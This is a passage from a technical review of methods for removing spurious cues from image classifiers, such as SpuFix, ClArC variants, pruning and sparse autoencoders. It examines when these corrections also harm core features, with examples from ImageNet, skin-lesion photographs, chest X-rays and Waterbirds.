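SpuFix also leaves part of the cue's effect in place, because it measures from the class average. Suppose a cue adds an amount s to the class score whenever it is present, it is present in a share p of the training images, and a single component captures all of this. A picture with the cue then has α = (1 − p)s, and a picture without it has α = −ps. SpuFix sets the positive value to zero and keeps the negative one, so the cue still makes a difference of ps. This removes 85% of the effect of a feeder that appears in 15% of the photographs, but only 10% of the effect of a cue that appears in 90% of them. Real components won't fit these assumptions exactly, but the method should generally work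 best on cues that appear in a minority of the photographs.

### Does this avoid the zebra problem?

If we used SpuFix to correct the class "horse" for hurdles, the score for "zebra" would stay the same. SpuFix also never raises a score, so if the network predicts "zebra" and nobody has marked a cue for "zebra", it will still predict "zebra" after the correction. This holds however much the hurdle and the stripes overlap inside the network, which is an advantage over projecting a direction out of the activations. We can also use SpuFix to subtract the water jet from "fireboat" and leave it in "fountain".

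Correction can still harm the corrected class. If a component responds to both the cue and a core feature, a clean picture in which that feature is strong loses part of its score. Correcting "horse" could then make the network label some horses "zebra", whereas P-ClArC made it label a zebra "horse".

The measured loss of accuracy is only partly reassuring. Neuhaus and colleagues had marked components that mostly showed something other than the class object, which excluded many of the cases where subtraction would do the most harm. Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a network could misclassify every image of one class and lose only 0.1 percentage points overall.

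### One unit, two labels

Singla and Feizi introduced the labelling procedure that Wang and colleagues later used, and applied it to single units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Five crowd workers judged whether each unit responded to part of the main object, to a separate object or to the background, and the majority answer became the label. The workers saw heatmaps and versions of the images altered to amplify whatever the unit responds to. They judged 1,160 combinations of class and unit across 232 classes and marked 160 as spurious.

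*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes, which gave 4,370 core labels and the 630 spurious ones that Wang and colleagues also report. In 15 classes, all five units were spurious. One unit seems to respond to mountains. Workers marked it as spurious for "Alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski", and as core for three landscape classes, including "valley" and "volcano". Both kinds of label are correct, because a mountain is part of a valley but not part of a marmot.

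The flower unit from the daisy and butterfly example is also spurious for "bee". Singla and colleagues took the 65 bee photographs that activated it most and added noise to the regions where it responded. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy on these photographs fell from 86.2% to 44.6%.

Neuhaus and colleagues point out that some of these double labels arise because the network has only 2,048 units for 1,000 classes. Workers sometimes labelled the same unit core for one class and spurious for another although the pictures showed quite different things. The votes are also noisy. For "groom", four of the five units responded to nearly the same pictures, but workers marked three of them as spurious and one as core, mostly by three votes to two. Deleting a unit removes its response for both classes, whether it responds to one thing that matters to both or to two unrelated things.

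Wang and colleagues used the same labels to rank the photographs of each class by the strength of their spurious cues, and tested 89 networks on the ten test images at each end of the ranking. Accuracy was 10 to 30 points lower when the cues were weak. But in 15.7% of the classes, the networks did worse when the cues were strong. The most striking case is "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2% lower. The cue is the car's metal body, a core feature of several car classes, so the more of the car is visible, the more likely the network is to predict one of those classes instead.

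These are partly problems with the labels. In the five classes with the largest reversals, 80% of the photographs with strong cues contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of those with weak cues. A network can therefore be marked wrong for naming an object that is in the picture, such as a whole sports car.

Still, class-wise subtraction could backfire on "car wheel". Removing the car body's contribution lowers the "car wheel" score on the same pictures where a car class already scores higher, and it leaves the car classes' scores unchanged. Neuhaus and colleagues don't report results for this case.

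### Cues on or in front of the object

Many of the cues are not in the background. The instructions to the crowd workers gave graffiti on a freight car and wires in front of a cougar as examples of things that are not part of the object, though both overlap it in the picture.

Singla and colleagues list many such foreground cues and the effect of adding noise to them. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the 65 photographs per class that activated the unit most strongly. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, and the version here has the same design as the ViT-B/32 in the last column.

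| Class | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B7 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 41.5 | 21.5 | 58.5 | 10.8 |
| Cougar | 43.1 | 7.7 | 72.3 | 6.2 |
| Fireboat | 33.8 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 3.1 |
| Matchstick | 43.1 | 15.4 | 44.6 | 4.6 |

The fireboat cue is probably the water jet, and the cougar cue is probably the wire of an enclosure. Networks differ greatly, so a finding about one may not hold for another.

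But when the wire runs across the cougar, noise on the wire also lands on the animal. The drop in accuracy then includes damage to the core features and overstates how much the network relied on the wire. Some networks are also more sensitive to noise than others, wherever it lands. For this reason, Singla and colleagues also compared each network's accuracy when noise covered the core regions with its accuracy when noise covered everything else. They divided the difference by the largest difference possible at that network's average accuracy under noise. A higher value means more reliance on the core regions. Convolutional networks, such as ResNets, averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23. The two CLIP transformers had the lowest values of all 42 networks, at 0.14 and 0.12.

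Wang and colleagues got a more favourable result for CLIP using unaltered photographs. CLIP did better on photographs with weak cues than its accuracy on photographs with strong cues would suggest. The two tests measure different things, because a network can be sensitive to noise around an object and still recognise the object in an unusual setting. The test without noise seems more relevant for predicting mistakes on ordinary photographs.

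A model can also rely more on the background than on the object. A standard ResNet-50 had 95.4% accuracy on the class "drake". Noise on any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any one of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Singla and Feizi found that in 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious unit, noise on some spurious cue lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core feature.

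Singla and colleagues also tried to train networks to depend on the core regions. They added noise outside those regions in about half of the training batches, and penalised the network if changing pixels there affected its training error. Accuracy with noise outside the core regions rose from 52.0% to 63.9%. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same, at 74.37% with ordinary training and 74.95% with the new method, a difference within the variation between runs.

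This is a form of feature isolation that separates regions of the picture rather than features inside the network. It can teach a network to ignore the water around a drake. But a core region that covers the side of a freight car also covers the graffiti on it, so the training gives the network no reason to ignore the graffiti.

### When the cue corrects a mistake

A spurious cue can also prevent errors caused by a network's core features. Singla and colleagues looked for this in the 324 classes with at least one spurious and one core unit. For each class, they compared the pictures the adversarially trained network correctly assigned to the class with those it wrongly assigned to it.

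In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned pictures activated the spurious units more and the core units less than the correctly assigned ones did, as expected when the cue misleads the network. In 17 classes, the wrongly assigned pictures activated the core units more and the spurious units less. In the remaining 223 classes, both kinds of unit responded more strongly to the same group of pictures.

In one of their example photographs, most of a matchstick is outside the frame. The core units respond only weakly, but the flame is visible, and the network correctly predicts "matchstick". A network that did not use flames as a cue might well get this picture wrong.

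The 17 classes are a fairly weak reason for caution, because the comparison uses average activations and nobody removed the cues from these classes to see whether accuracy fell. The comparison also can't show whether the flame would mislead the network on other pictures, such as one of a burning candle. Singla and colleagues conclude that removing spurious features completely "may have unintended consequences", and recommend checking the effect class by class.

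### The watermark on the cartons

The watermark in ImageNet's "carton" class comes closest to looking like a core feature of its own class. Some of the training photographs have this watermark, in Chinese characters, across them, and many cardboard boxes also have print on them.

Anders and colleagues found the watermark by grouping heatmaps, the approach that had revealed the copyright tag on the horse pictures. Besides P-ClArC, they propose A-ClArC, which adds the cue to pictures of other classes and trains the network further so that the cue no longer predicts the class.

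Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues proposed another approach, DRSA, in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. DRSA divides a layer's activations into subspaces at right angles, chosen so that each accounts for a distinct part of the evidence for a class. Each subspace has its own heatmap. For "carton", one subspace picked out the watermark. The researchers subtracted its contribution from the "carton" score, much as SpuFix does with a component.

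In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested how far the problem extends by adding a translucent watermark in Chinese characters to every ImageNet test image. Accuracy on the resulting dataset, ImageNet-W, fell for nearly every network they tested, including recent ones trained on much larger collections, though these generally lost less than a standard ResNet-50. Accuracy on cartons rose, so the networks were using the watermark as evidence for a carton. The watermark also covers part of each picture, which could lower accuracy by itself.

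ImageNet-W measures reliance on the watermark, not the side effects of removing it. Apparently no one has measured whether a correction also weakens a model's use of the legitimate lettering on boxes. Accuracy on all carton photographs without a watermark wouldn't show this, because it combines printed boxes with plain ones. A test would have to split those photographs by whether the box has print on it, and compare accuracy on the two groups before and after the correction.

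## Medical images: reflections and pale skin

Skin-cancer photographs come closer than ImageNet's cartons to a measured case of a spurious cue that looks like the true class. Bareeva and colleagues tested P-ClArC and R-ClArC on ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions with eight diagnoses. They found that the direction for one spurious cue, a bright reflection, also responds to pale skin and white patches on the skin.

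They worked with three cues that occur naturally in the collection:

- Reflections of a lamp go with benign keratosis, a group of harmless growths.
- Band-aids go with ordinary moles.
- Skin-marker ink goes with both.

All three count as evidence for a harmless diagnosis, so a network that relies on them could miss a melanoma, the dangerous kind of lesion, because of a band-aid next to it.

### Pasting reflections onto clean photographs

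To get pairs of pictures with and without a reflection, Bareeva and colleagues cut reflections out of real photographs. They fitted a first CAV to photographs with reflections, used heatmaps to find where in each picture the reflection was, and discarded by hand the heatmaps that highlighted something else. Then they blended each reflection into a clean photograph, pixel by pixel:

new pixel = w × (pixel with reflection) + (1 − w) × (clean pixel)

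where w is the heatmap's value at that pixel. They did this for 1,000 clean photographs of benign keratosis and computed the pattern CAV from the resulting pairs.

They checked the CAV the same way they had for the green box, by averaging its cosine similarity with the change in activations caused by adding a reflection to a photograph.

| How they computed the reflection CAV | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
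|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, pasted pairs | 0.617 | 0.919 | 0.655 |
| Pattern, ordinary photographs | 0.469 | 0.885 | 0.332 |
| Classifier weights, pasted pairs | 0.343 | 0.180 | 0.093 |
| Classifier weights, ordinary photographs | 0.328 | 0.430 | 0.424 |

The pattern CAV from pasted pairs fits best in every network, and the corrections below use it. But a similarity of 0.617 is not close. For a pair with exactly that similarity, the CAV accounts for 0.617², or 38%, of the squared length of the movement, and projecting it out leaves the other 62%. In VGG16, the CAV would account for 84%. The CAVs for band-aids and ink fit worse, with a similarity of 0.406 each in ResNet18. Band-aids differ in colour, size and position, so perhaps no single direction could fit them all.

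### Clean photographs that look like reflections

Bareeva and colleagues plotted 500 random clean photographs along the reflection CAV in ResNet18. As with the green box, the photographs were widely spread, and those furthest towards the reflection end showed pale skin or white patches. Reflections are bright, whitish spots, so this is expected if the network represents them partly by their colour.

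White patches may well matter for the diagnosis. *CBVLM* (2025) includes regression structures among its concepts for diagnosing melanoma. These are whitish, scar-like areas where a lesion has lost its pigment. Pale skin is a feature of the patient rather than the lesion, but a network might still need it to judge how dark the lesion is. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues also warn in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) that colour patterns which indicate a lesion may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone.

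But no clinician judged whether the white patches in these photographs were regression structures or anything else of diagnostic value. Bareeva and colleagues write only that such features "could be important for prediction".

Some of the "clean" photographs might also contain unlabelled reflections. Pahde and colleagues found a similar problem when they ranked ISIC2019 photographs along a CAV for rulers: the top 1% of those without a ruler label showed rulers. A small reflection is probably easier to overlook than a ruler, and easier to confuse with a white patch. Unlabelled reflections could therefore explain some of the white spots, but not the pale skin.

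Bareeva and colleagues also compared the CAVs of all three cues with the average direction of the clean photographs of each diagnosis. These weren't at right angles either, but this is weaker evidence that the cues look like the diagnoses. A band-aid doesn't look like a mole, but the two share a label in training, and a shared label seems to have been enough to entangle the green box with a class of birds. The reflection could overlap with benign keratosis for the same reason, even if the two don't look alike.

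### Removing all three cues

P-ClArC removed the three directions together, after the last convolutional layer. Each cell gives accuracy on clean photographs, then the F1 score.

| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% / 79.4% | 79.5% / 73.2% | 85.3% / 82.0% |
| P-ClArC | 61.0% / 21.5% | 63.8% / 30.9% | 51.5% / 8.5% |
| R-ClArC, class condition | 83.3% / 79.1% | 78.2% / 72.4% | 78.6% / 71.6% |
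| R-ClArC, cue condition | 83.0% / 79.0% | 79.2% / 72.4% | 83.5% / 79.8% |
| R-ClArC, both conditions | 83.0% / 79.0% | 79.2% / 73.0% | 84.4% / 81.2% |

The F1 score for a diagnosis is high only if the network finds most of its cases and rarely gives that label to anything else. The published score appears to be the unweighted average over the eight diagnoses, so a rare one counts as much as a common one. Poor results on rare diagnoses lower accuracy less, because about half of the photographs in ISIC2019 show moles.

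P-ClArC harmed EfficientNet-B0 the most. The published accuracy of 51.5% and average F1 score of 8.5% are exactly what a network would get by calling every lesion a mole if 51.5% of the lesions were moles. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.515 / 1.515 = 0.68 for moles and zero for the other seven diagnoses, which averages 8.5%. So P-ClArC apparently left the network calling every lesion a mole, including every melanoma, which is hard to tell from the accuracy alone. The other two networks kept more of their ability, but their F1 scores imply that they also lost most of it outside the most common diagnosis.

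When R-ClArC used both conditions, it brought both scores back to within about a point of the uncorrected networks. The class condition here limits correction to band-aids and ink when the network predicts a mole, and to ink and reflections when it predicts a keratosis, so the method leaves photographs classified as melanoma unchanged. The cue detectors were right on 91.8% to 100% of held-out photographs.

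The class condition alone worked less well in EfficientNet-B0, where accuracy fell by 6.7 points and F1 by 10.4. Keratoses are one of eight diagnoses and make up roughly a tenth of the collection, so this is about the loss one would expect if the correction turned every predicted keratosis into a mole.

### Photographs that do contain a cue

R-ClArC leaves most clean photographs unchanged, so its good scores on them are weak evidence of how well the correction works. The photographs with a real band-aid, ink mark or reflection are more informative, but there are few of them. All the published percentages are consistent with a test set of 56 photographs and, if so, each photograph accounts for 1.8 percentage points.

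| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 78.6% | 83.9% |
| P-ClArC | 80.4% | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| R-ClArC, cue condition | 82.1% | 82.1% | 60.7% |
| R-ClArC, both conditions | 80.4% | 83.9% | 58.9% |

In EfficientNet-B0, R-ClArC with the cue condition has the same accuracy as P-ClArC on these photographs, and the same F1 score of 18.9%. Both scores are consistent with a network that labels all 56 lesions as moles, when only 34 are. The conditions therefore protected the clean photographs, but the corrected ones were damaged as badly as before. Even a perfect correction should lose some accuracy here, because the cues still appear with their usual diagnoses and help the uncorrected network, but it wouldn't make the network give every lesion the same label.

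Bareeva and colleagues ran a harder test by pasting a reflection onto every test photograph, regardless of diagnosis. Each cell again gives accuracy, then F1.

| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% / 50.2% | 20.1% / 17.7% | 57.9% / 57.1% |
| P-ClArC | 45.1% / 14.4% | 56.8% / 24.3% | 51.7% / 8.5% |
| R-ClArC, class condition | 59.5% / 52.4% | 47.7% / 32.1% | 65.7% / 53.0% |
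| R-ClArC, cue condition | 46.2% / 43.8% | 27.6% / 15.4% | 59.8% / 45.1% |
| R-ClArC, both conditions | 50.3% / 50.2% | 27.4% / 20.8% | 63.0% / 56.3% |

The reflections lowered accuracy in all three networks, most of all in VGG16, where it fell from 79.5% on clean photographs to 20.1%. P-ClArC raised VGG16's accuracy to 56.8% but made the other two networks less accurate. VGG16 also had the best-fitting reflection CAV, though with only three networks this match may be due to chance.

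In this test, R-ClArC consistently beats the uncorrected networks in accuracy under the class condition. Bareeva and colleagues draw that conclusion about R-ClArC in general, but ResNet18 gains only 0.2 points with both conditions and loses 3.9 with the cue condition alone, and every version of the correction lowers EfficientNet-B0's F1 score. No correction brought any network near its accuracy on clean photographs, perhaps partly because a pasted reflection hides some of the picture.

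### How much of the damage is due to likeness?

We can't tell from this experiment, because P-ClArC removed all three cues together and there are no published results for removing the reflection alone. The closest comparison is the cue condition in the last table. A perfect detector would find a reflection in every photograph and a band-aid or ink in only a few, so R-ClArC would mostly remove one direction where P-ClArC removes three. In ResNet18 the F1 score was 43.8% with the cue condition and 14.4% with P-ClArC, which might mean that most of the damage came from the other two directions. But the detector may have missed many of the pasted reflections, as the small change in the heatmap suggests. The reflection's share fell only from 23.9% to 22.1%, compared with 19.0% under P-ClArC.

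Cues that don't look like any disease can also be costly to remove. Pahde and colleagues planted three cues in medical images and corrected a ResNet50 for each:

| Planted cue | P-ClArC | R-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black microscope-like circle, skin lesions | 82% | 87% | 86% |
| Timestamp, endoscopy pictures | 83% | 97% | 97% |
| Extra brightness, chest X-rays | 72% | 81% | 82% |

The figures are accuracies on clean images. RR-ClArC trains the network further without deleting anything, using a penalty on how strongly its prediction responds to a change along the CAV. The gap between P-ClArC and the other two methods is biggest for the timestamp, which doesn't look like any gut abnormality. Extra brightness is more like what a radiologist looks at, but the gap for it is smaller. The datasets differ in too many ways for this to be evidence that a cue's resemblance to the true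 class doesn't matter.

The removal that did the least damage targeted another cue in skin photographs. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, studied the coloured calibration patches that appear in nearly half of their benign photographs and in none of the malignant ones. They found the last-layer units of a ResNet18 whose heatmaps fell mostly on the patch, and set those units' weights to zero. This barely changed accuracy on lesions without a patch, which went from 57% to 59% for malignant lesions and from 92% to 90% for benign ones. But it also helped little, since accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose only from 37% to 40%. Le and colleagues left in place other units that responded to the patch in some photographs and to the lesion in others. Deleting a few units is much milder than projecting out three directions,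 so the small loss can't be attributed to the patch's appearance.

A test to isolate the effect of likeness would remove only the reflection direction and compare melanomas with and without white patches, as marked by a dermatologist. If likeness causes the losses, they should occur mostly in the melanomas with white patches. A similar test could compare ink that resembles pigment with ink that doesn't. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) provides hand-drawn masks of the ink marks in ISIC2019. The marks can be black, purple, green, red or blue, and some lie on the lesion itself.

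### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The chest drain is a second medical cue that may resemble the finding, and the effect of removing this cue has been measured. In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. The edge of the lung can then appear as a thin line on an X-ray. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that also shows up as a line, so a network can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without.

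It is less certain whether the two lines look alike to a network. *From Embeddings to Accuracy* reports that a classifier with seven categories labelled 19.5% of the pneumothorax images "nasogastric tube" (a feeding tube through the nose), and suggests that the classifier sometimes mistakes trapped air for a tube. But patients with a collapsed lung often have tubes in them, so the classifier may have recognised real tubes in some of these images.

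*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* reports the removal experiment, in which researchers trained a linear classifier on the outputs of a fixed network for chest X-rays. Half of the 1,152 training images showed a pneumothorax and a drain, and the other half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. The researchers computed the drain's direction from 600 other images in which drains were equally common with and without a pneumothorax. This balance should keep information about the disease out of the direction, except for any features that a drain and a lung edge share.

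Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% without a correction and 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Erasing the drain direction closed most of that gap, and so did penalising the classifier for relying on it. This is mildly encouraging, because destroying the evidence of the lung edge should have lowered accuracy on pneumothorax without a drain, one of the four groups. But even the balanced classifier was poor, so accuracy had little room to fall, and with 25 test patients per group, one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers also didn't measure how much the drain direction overlaps with the lung-edge direction.

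A language model then picked out internal features that looked spurious, without using any drain labels. Penalising reliance on up to eight directions derived from those features matched or outperformed the balanced classifier in several cases. One possible reason is that drains vary in which side they are on and the path they take, so a single direction misses part of them. Another is that the chosen features also covered other cues, such as electrode leads and image borders.

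Drain labels are a weak point in this research. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five X-rays from another collection that an automatic detector had labelled drain-free, and three showed a drain. The labels in the removal experiment also came from a detector. If they contain similar errors, some of the test images labelled drain-free also show drains.

A different approach is to show the network what the lung edge looks like. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a system whose training images included markings of the detached lung lining. On 3,062 X-rays from one hospital it reached an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.778 for established systems without such markings, and tubes misled it significantly less. The developers also changed the network's design and its training images, so the markings may not account for all of the improvement.

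## Isolating features inside pretrained models

Most people who need an image classifier start from a pretrained network, which someone else has trained on a large, general collection of images. They either train it further or freeze it and fit a small classifier to its activations. The pretraining data may not contain the new task's spurious correlation, so pretraining should be less likely than training on planted cues to merge core and spurious features.

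Waterbirds is the usual test. Its birds are pasted onto their backgrounds, so it is clear which pixels belong to the class and which to the cue. The test set has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. Worst-group accuracy before any correction ranges from 22% to 72% in the studies below, so the sizes of their improvements aren't directly comparable.

### Sorting single neurons

In the easiest case, some neurons (units) would respond only to the background, and one could delete them and keep the rest. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried this in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023). They knew the background of every training image and had an automatically drawn outline of every bird. They used two frozen convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and RegNetY, and a frozen vision transformer trained without labels, DINOv2.

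For each neuron they traced its activation back to the pixels and computed

s = (average contribution of a bird pixel) − (average contribution of a background pixel)

using the size of each contribution and ignoring its sign. They averaged s over the training images, kept the neurons with the highest values and fitted a linear classifier to those.

Keeping only the best 100 of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. A classifier fitted to images with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%, which Darbinyan and colleagues treat as the upper bound, so deleting neurons closed only a third of the gap. RegNetY also improved, but DINOv2 got worse, probably because its neurons respond to both bird and background.

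They also applied a random rotation to the activations, which keeps all the information but spreads each feature over many neurons. After the rotation, selecting neurons no longer helped, and the best 300 in ResNet-50 gave only 55.8%. So the original neurons partly separate bird from background, but not enough for deletion to work well.

Le and colleagues use a similar measure, the neuron spurious score. They draw a heatmap for one neuron with Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method, and keep only the strongest region. The score is

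s-score = (part of that region that lies on the cue) / (whole region)

averaged over 50 training images. If the region covers ten squares of the picture and eight of them lie on the cue, that image contributes 0.8.

In a ResNet18 fine-tuned on skin lesions, where the cue is a coloured calibration patch, neuron scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons above 0.7 responded consistently to the patch, and those below 0.2 to the lesion. Those in between responded to the patch in some photographs and to the lesion in others. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the average score was only 0.23 on skin lesions and 0.14 on Waterbirds, and no set of spurious neurons stood out.

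Le and colleagues suggest this happens because a transformer combines information from the whole picture, which spreads out the heatmaps. That explanation fits the small calibration patch better than Waterbirds, where the background usually fills most of the picture, so a spread-out heatmap should overlap much of it and score high. The score is also zero when a heatmap has no strong region, so a low average is ambiguous. Still, the result agrees with the DINOv2 result.

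### What pruning did

Switching off the neurons above 0.7 barely improved accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch, as the section on medical images describes. It helped slightly more in models with a new last layer fitted to balanced data, raising their worst-group accuracy from 51% to 56%.

Deep Feature Reweighting, the usual form of last-layer retraining, raised worst-group accuracy much further, from 37% to 71%. It set 80% of the last layer's weights to zero, yet the average spurious score only fell from 0.40 to 0.39. It apparently works by combining mixed neurons better and doesn't particularly avoid the spurious ones.

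Pruning can do as well if it cuts connections throughout the network. PruSC, an earlier method that learns which connections to cut, raised worst-group accuracy to 73% and lowered the average spurious score to 0.18.

Le and colleagues also tried to cut out only the connections that encode the patch. They froze the weights and learned which ones to switch off, using training data in which no benign lesion had a patch.

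| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 92% | 93% |
| Benign, with patch | 99% | 93% |
| Malignant, no patch | 57% | 49% |
| Malignant, with patch | 37% | 45% |

The paper's text gives 99% for both benign groups after pruning, but its chart shows 93%. Pruning removed most of the patch's influence, but accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell by eight points. Le and colleagues conclude that the pruned connections also carried information needed to recognise malignant lesions.

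The drop has another possible explanation. No malignant lesion in the training data had a patch, so the absence of a patch was evidence of malignancy. A network that can no longer detect patches loses that evidence. The network may therefore have lost some of the eight points because it lost this cue, not because a core feature was damaged.

### A linear split into three parts

Even if every neuron mixes bird and background, some weighted sums of neurons may not. Darbinyan and colleagues looked for such sums with a linear autoencoder, which converts the activations z into a new list of numbers and then reconstructs z from that list. The new list has three parts: z_y for the label, z_c for the background and z_n for everything else. Training minimises

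L = error(label from z_y) + error + 10 ‖ẑ − z‖ + 50 HSIC(z_y, z_c)

The first two terms train each part to predict its target. The third keeps the reconstruction ẑ close to z, so the autoencoder has to store the remaining information in z_n. The last term uses HSIC, which measures statistical dependence between two sets of numbers, to push the core and spurious parts towards independence.

They repeated the rare images until all four groups were equally common, then trained the autoencoder on this balanced data. In the original data, bird and background nearly always match, so a core part that recognised birds perfectly would also predict the background, and the last term would penalise it for doing so.

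| Input to the linear classifier (ResNet-50) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All activations | 60.2% |
| 100 neurons with the highest bird scores | 67.7% |
| Core part z_y | 78.7% |
| 20 main directions of z_y | 81.7% |
| All activations, balanced data (upper bound) | 82.9% |

The fourth row uses principal component analysis. The encoder can only ignore a direction by shrinking it, so most of the remaining variation in z_y should come from core features. The same analysis on the original activations gave only 51.3%, because the directions with the most variation there usually include the background.

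The split also helped DINOv2, whose single neurons showed no useful division. A network can therefore represent two features along separate directions even when no neuron is specific to either.

This is a good result, but the autoencoder needs a background label for every training image. The comparison also lacks an ordinary classifier fitted to the same rebalanced training set, so some of the gain may come from the balancing. A linear split, like linear erasure, can't help if the cue and the core feature change the activations in the same direction.

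### Many features that are rarely active

A layer with 768 activations may represent thousands of features as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover them. It re-expresses the activations x as

x ≈ f₁(x) n₁ + f₂(x) n₂ + … + b

where each nⱼ is a direction, fⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j in this image and b is a constant. There are many more features than activations, but training penalises the use of many at once, or allows only a fixed number, so most strengths are zero for any given input. Ideally each feature then corresponds to one recognisable pattern, and one can remove the pattern by setting its strength to zero.

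A sparse autoencoder measures each feature with its encoder and subtracts it along nⱼ, so the two directions can differ, whereas P-ClArC measures and subtracts a cue along the same direction. If the autoencoder has learned a hurdle feature that stays at zero for zebras, switching that feature off leaves a zebra's representation unchanged, even though the hurdle direction overlaps with the stripe direction.

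Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested the approach on CLIP. For each layer they trained autoencoders with 49,152 features and selected feature j if

(mean of fⱼ with the cue) > (mean of fⱼ without the cue) + τ

They chose the threshold τ on validation images in two ways. The strict version maximised overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed version prioritised worst-group accuracy and allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%.

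| Task and cue | Before | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender, with blond hair as the cue | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, background as the cue | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

These are worst-group accuracies for the best layer. The CelebA percentages fit a test set with 180 faces per group, so the strict gain would be six faces. On Waterbirds the strict gain is about 14 of 642 birds. Joseph and colleagues also picked the best layer by its test results, which makes small gains look more reliable than they are. The relaxed gains are larger, and switching off random features changed almost nothing, so the selected features did matter.

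Overall accuracy rose slightly in the relaxed version, to 94.7% on CelebA and 70.1% on Waterbirds. Joseph and colleagues don't report accuracy for each of the other groups, which may have lost nothing or as much as several points. Some settings lowered accuracy on the worst group, to as little as 19.2% on Waterbirds. The strict version had no effect on Waterbirds in six of the twelve layers.

The selection rule may be part of the problem. It compares averages, as a pattern CAV does, and water backgrounds in the training data mostly appear with waterbirds. A feature for webbed feet or a seabird's beak could therefore be selected and removed along with the water features.

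The method did better against misleading text. CLIP can label a photograph "tiger" because the word is written on it. Joseph and colleagues added such text to ImageNet photographs and selected the features it activated, along with others that had similar directions, for a total of 495, or about 1% of all features. Switching these off in the last layer raised accuracy on three sets of photographs with misleading text from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points.

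### When switching a feature off does nothing

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) reports a much weaker effect with single features. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder on the last feature layer of a network that identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma then picked eight features that responded mostly to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings, and took the 50 image regions that activated each feature most.

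| Intervention | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Switching the feature off at its strongest location | 0% |
| Switching it off everywhere in the image | 0% |
| Blurring the matching region | 1.5% |
| Blurring that region and its neighbours | 22.0% |
| Blurring a random region and its neighbours | 4.5% |

The regions clearly mattered to the network, but no single feature did. Sharma attributes this to the evidence for an aircraft being spread across several features and locations. The wider blur also covers up to nine of the picture's 49 regions, so it removes far more than one feature.

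These were core features, which the network should use. But a spurious cue could also be spread over many features, and switching off one would then leave the prediction unchanged. Clean accuracy would stay high too, but only because the correction had done so little. Joseph and colleagues switched off whole sets of features, which is probably one reason they saw larger effects.

### Taking the background out of CLIP's embeddings

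A simpler decomposition of CLIP worked much better on Waterbirds. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) worked with CLIP's final output for an image, a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. CLIP also produces embeddings for text, so it can classify a bird without further training by comparing the image's embedding with those of "a landbird" and "a waterbird" and choosing the closer one.

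They first found the 50 directions along which the embeddings vary most. These directions usually mix several themes, so they rotated the directions with Varimax, a method that gives each image a few large coefficients and many small ones. For example, if two images have coefficients (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), turning the axes by 45 degrees changes these to about (1, 0) and (0, −1), so each image now depends on a single concept.

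To name the concepts, they compared them with descriptions such as "A {bird type} with a {background type} background". They counted a concept as spurious if its best-matching descriptions shared a background but named different birds. They then set its coefficient to zero and rebuilt the embedding. The method didn't require background labels for individual images.

| Waterbirds embedding | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
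|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 38.1% |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5% | 39.0% |
| Rebuilt without background concepts | 89.6% | 60.7% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 22.6 percentage points, and average accuracy rose too. The middle row shows that the gain came from removing the background concepts rather than compressing the embedding.

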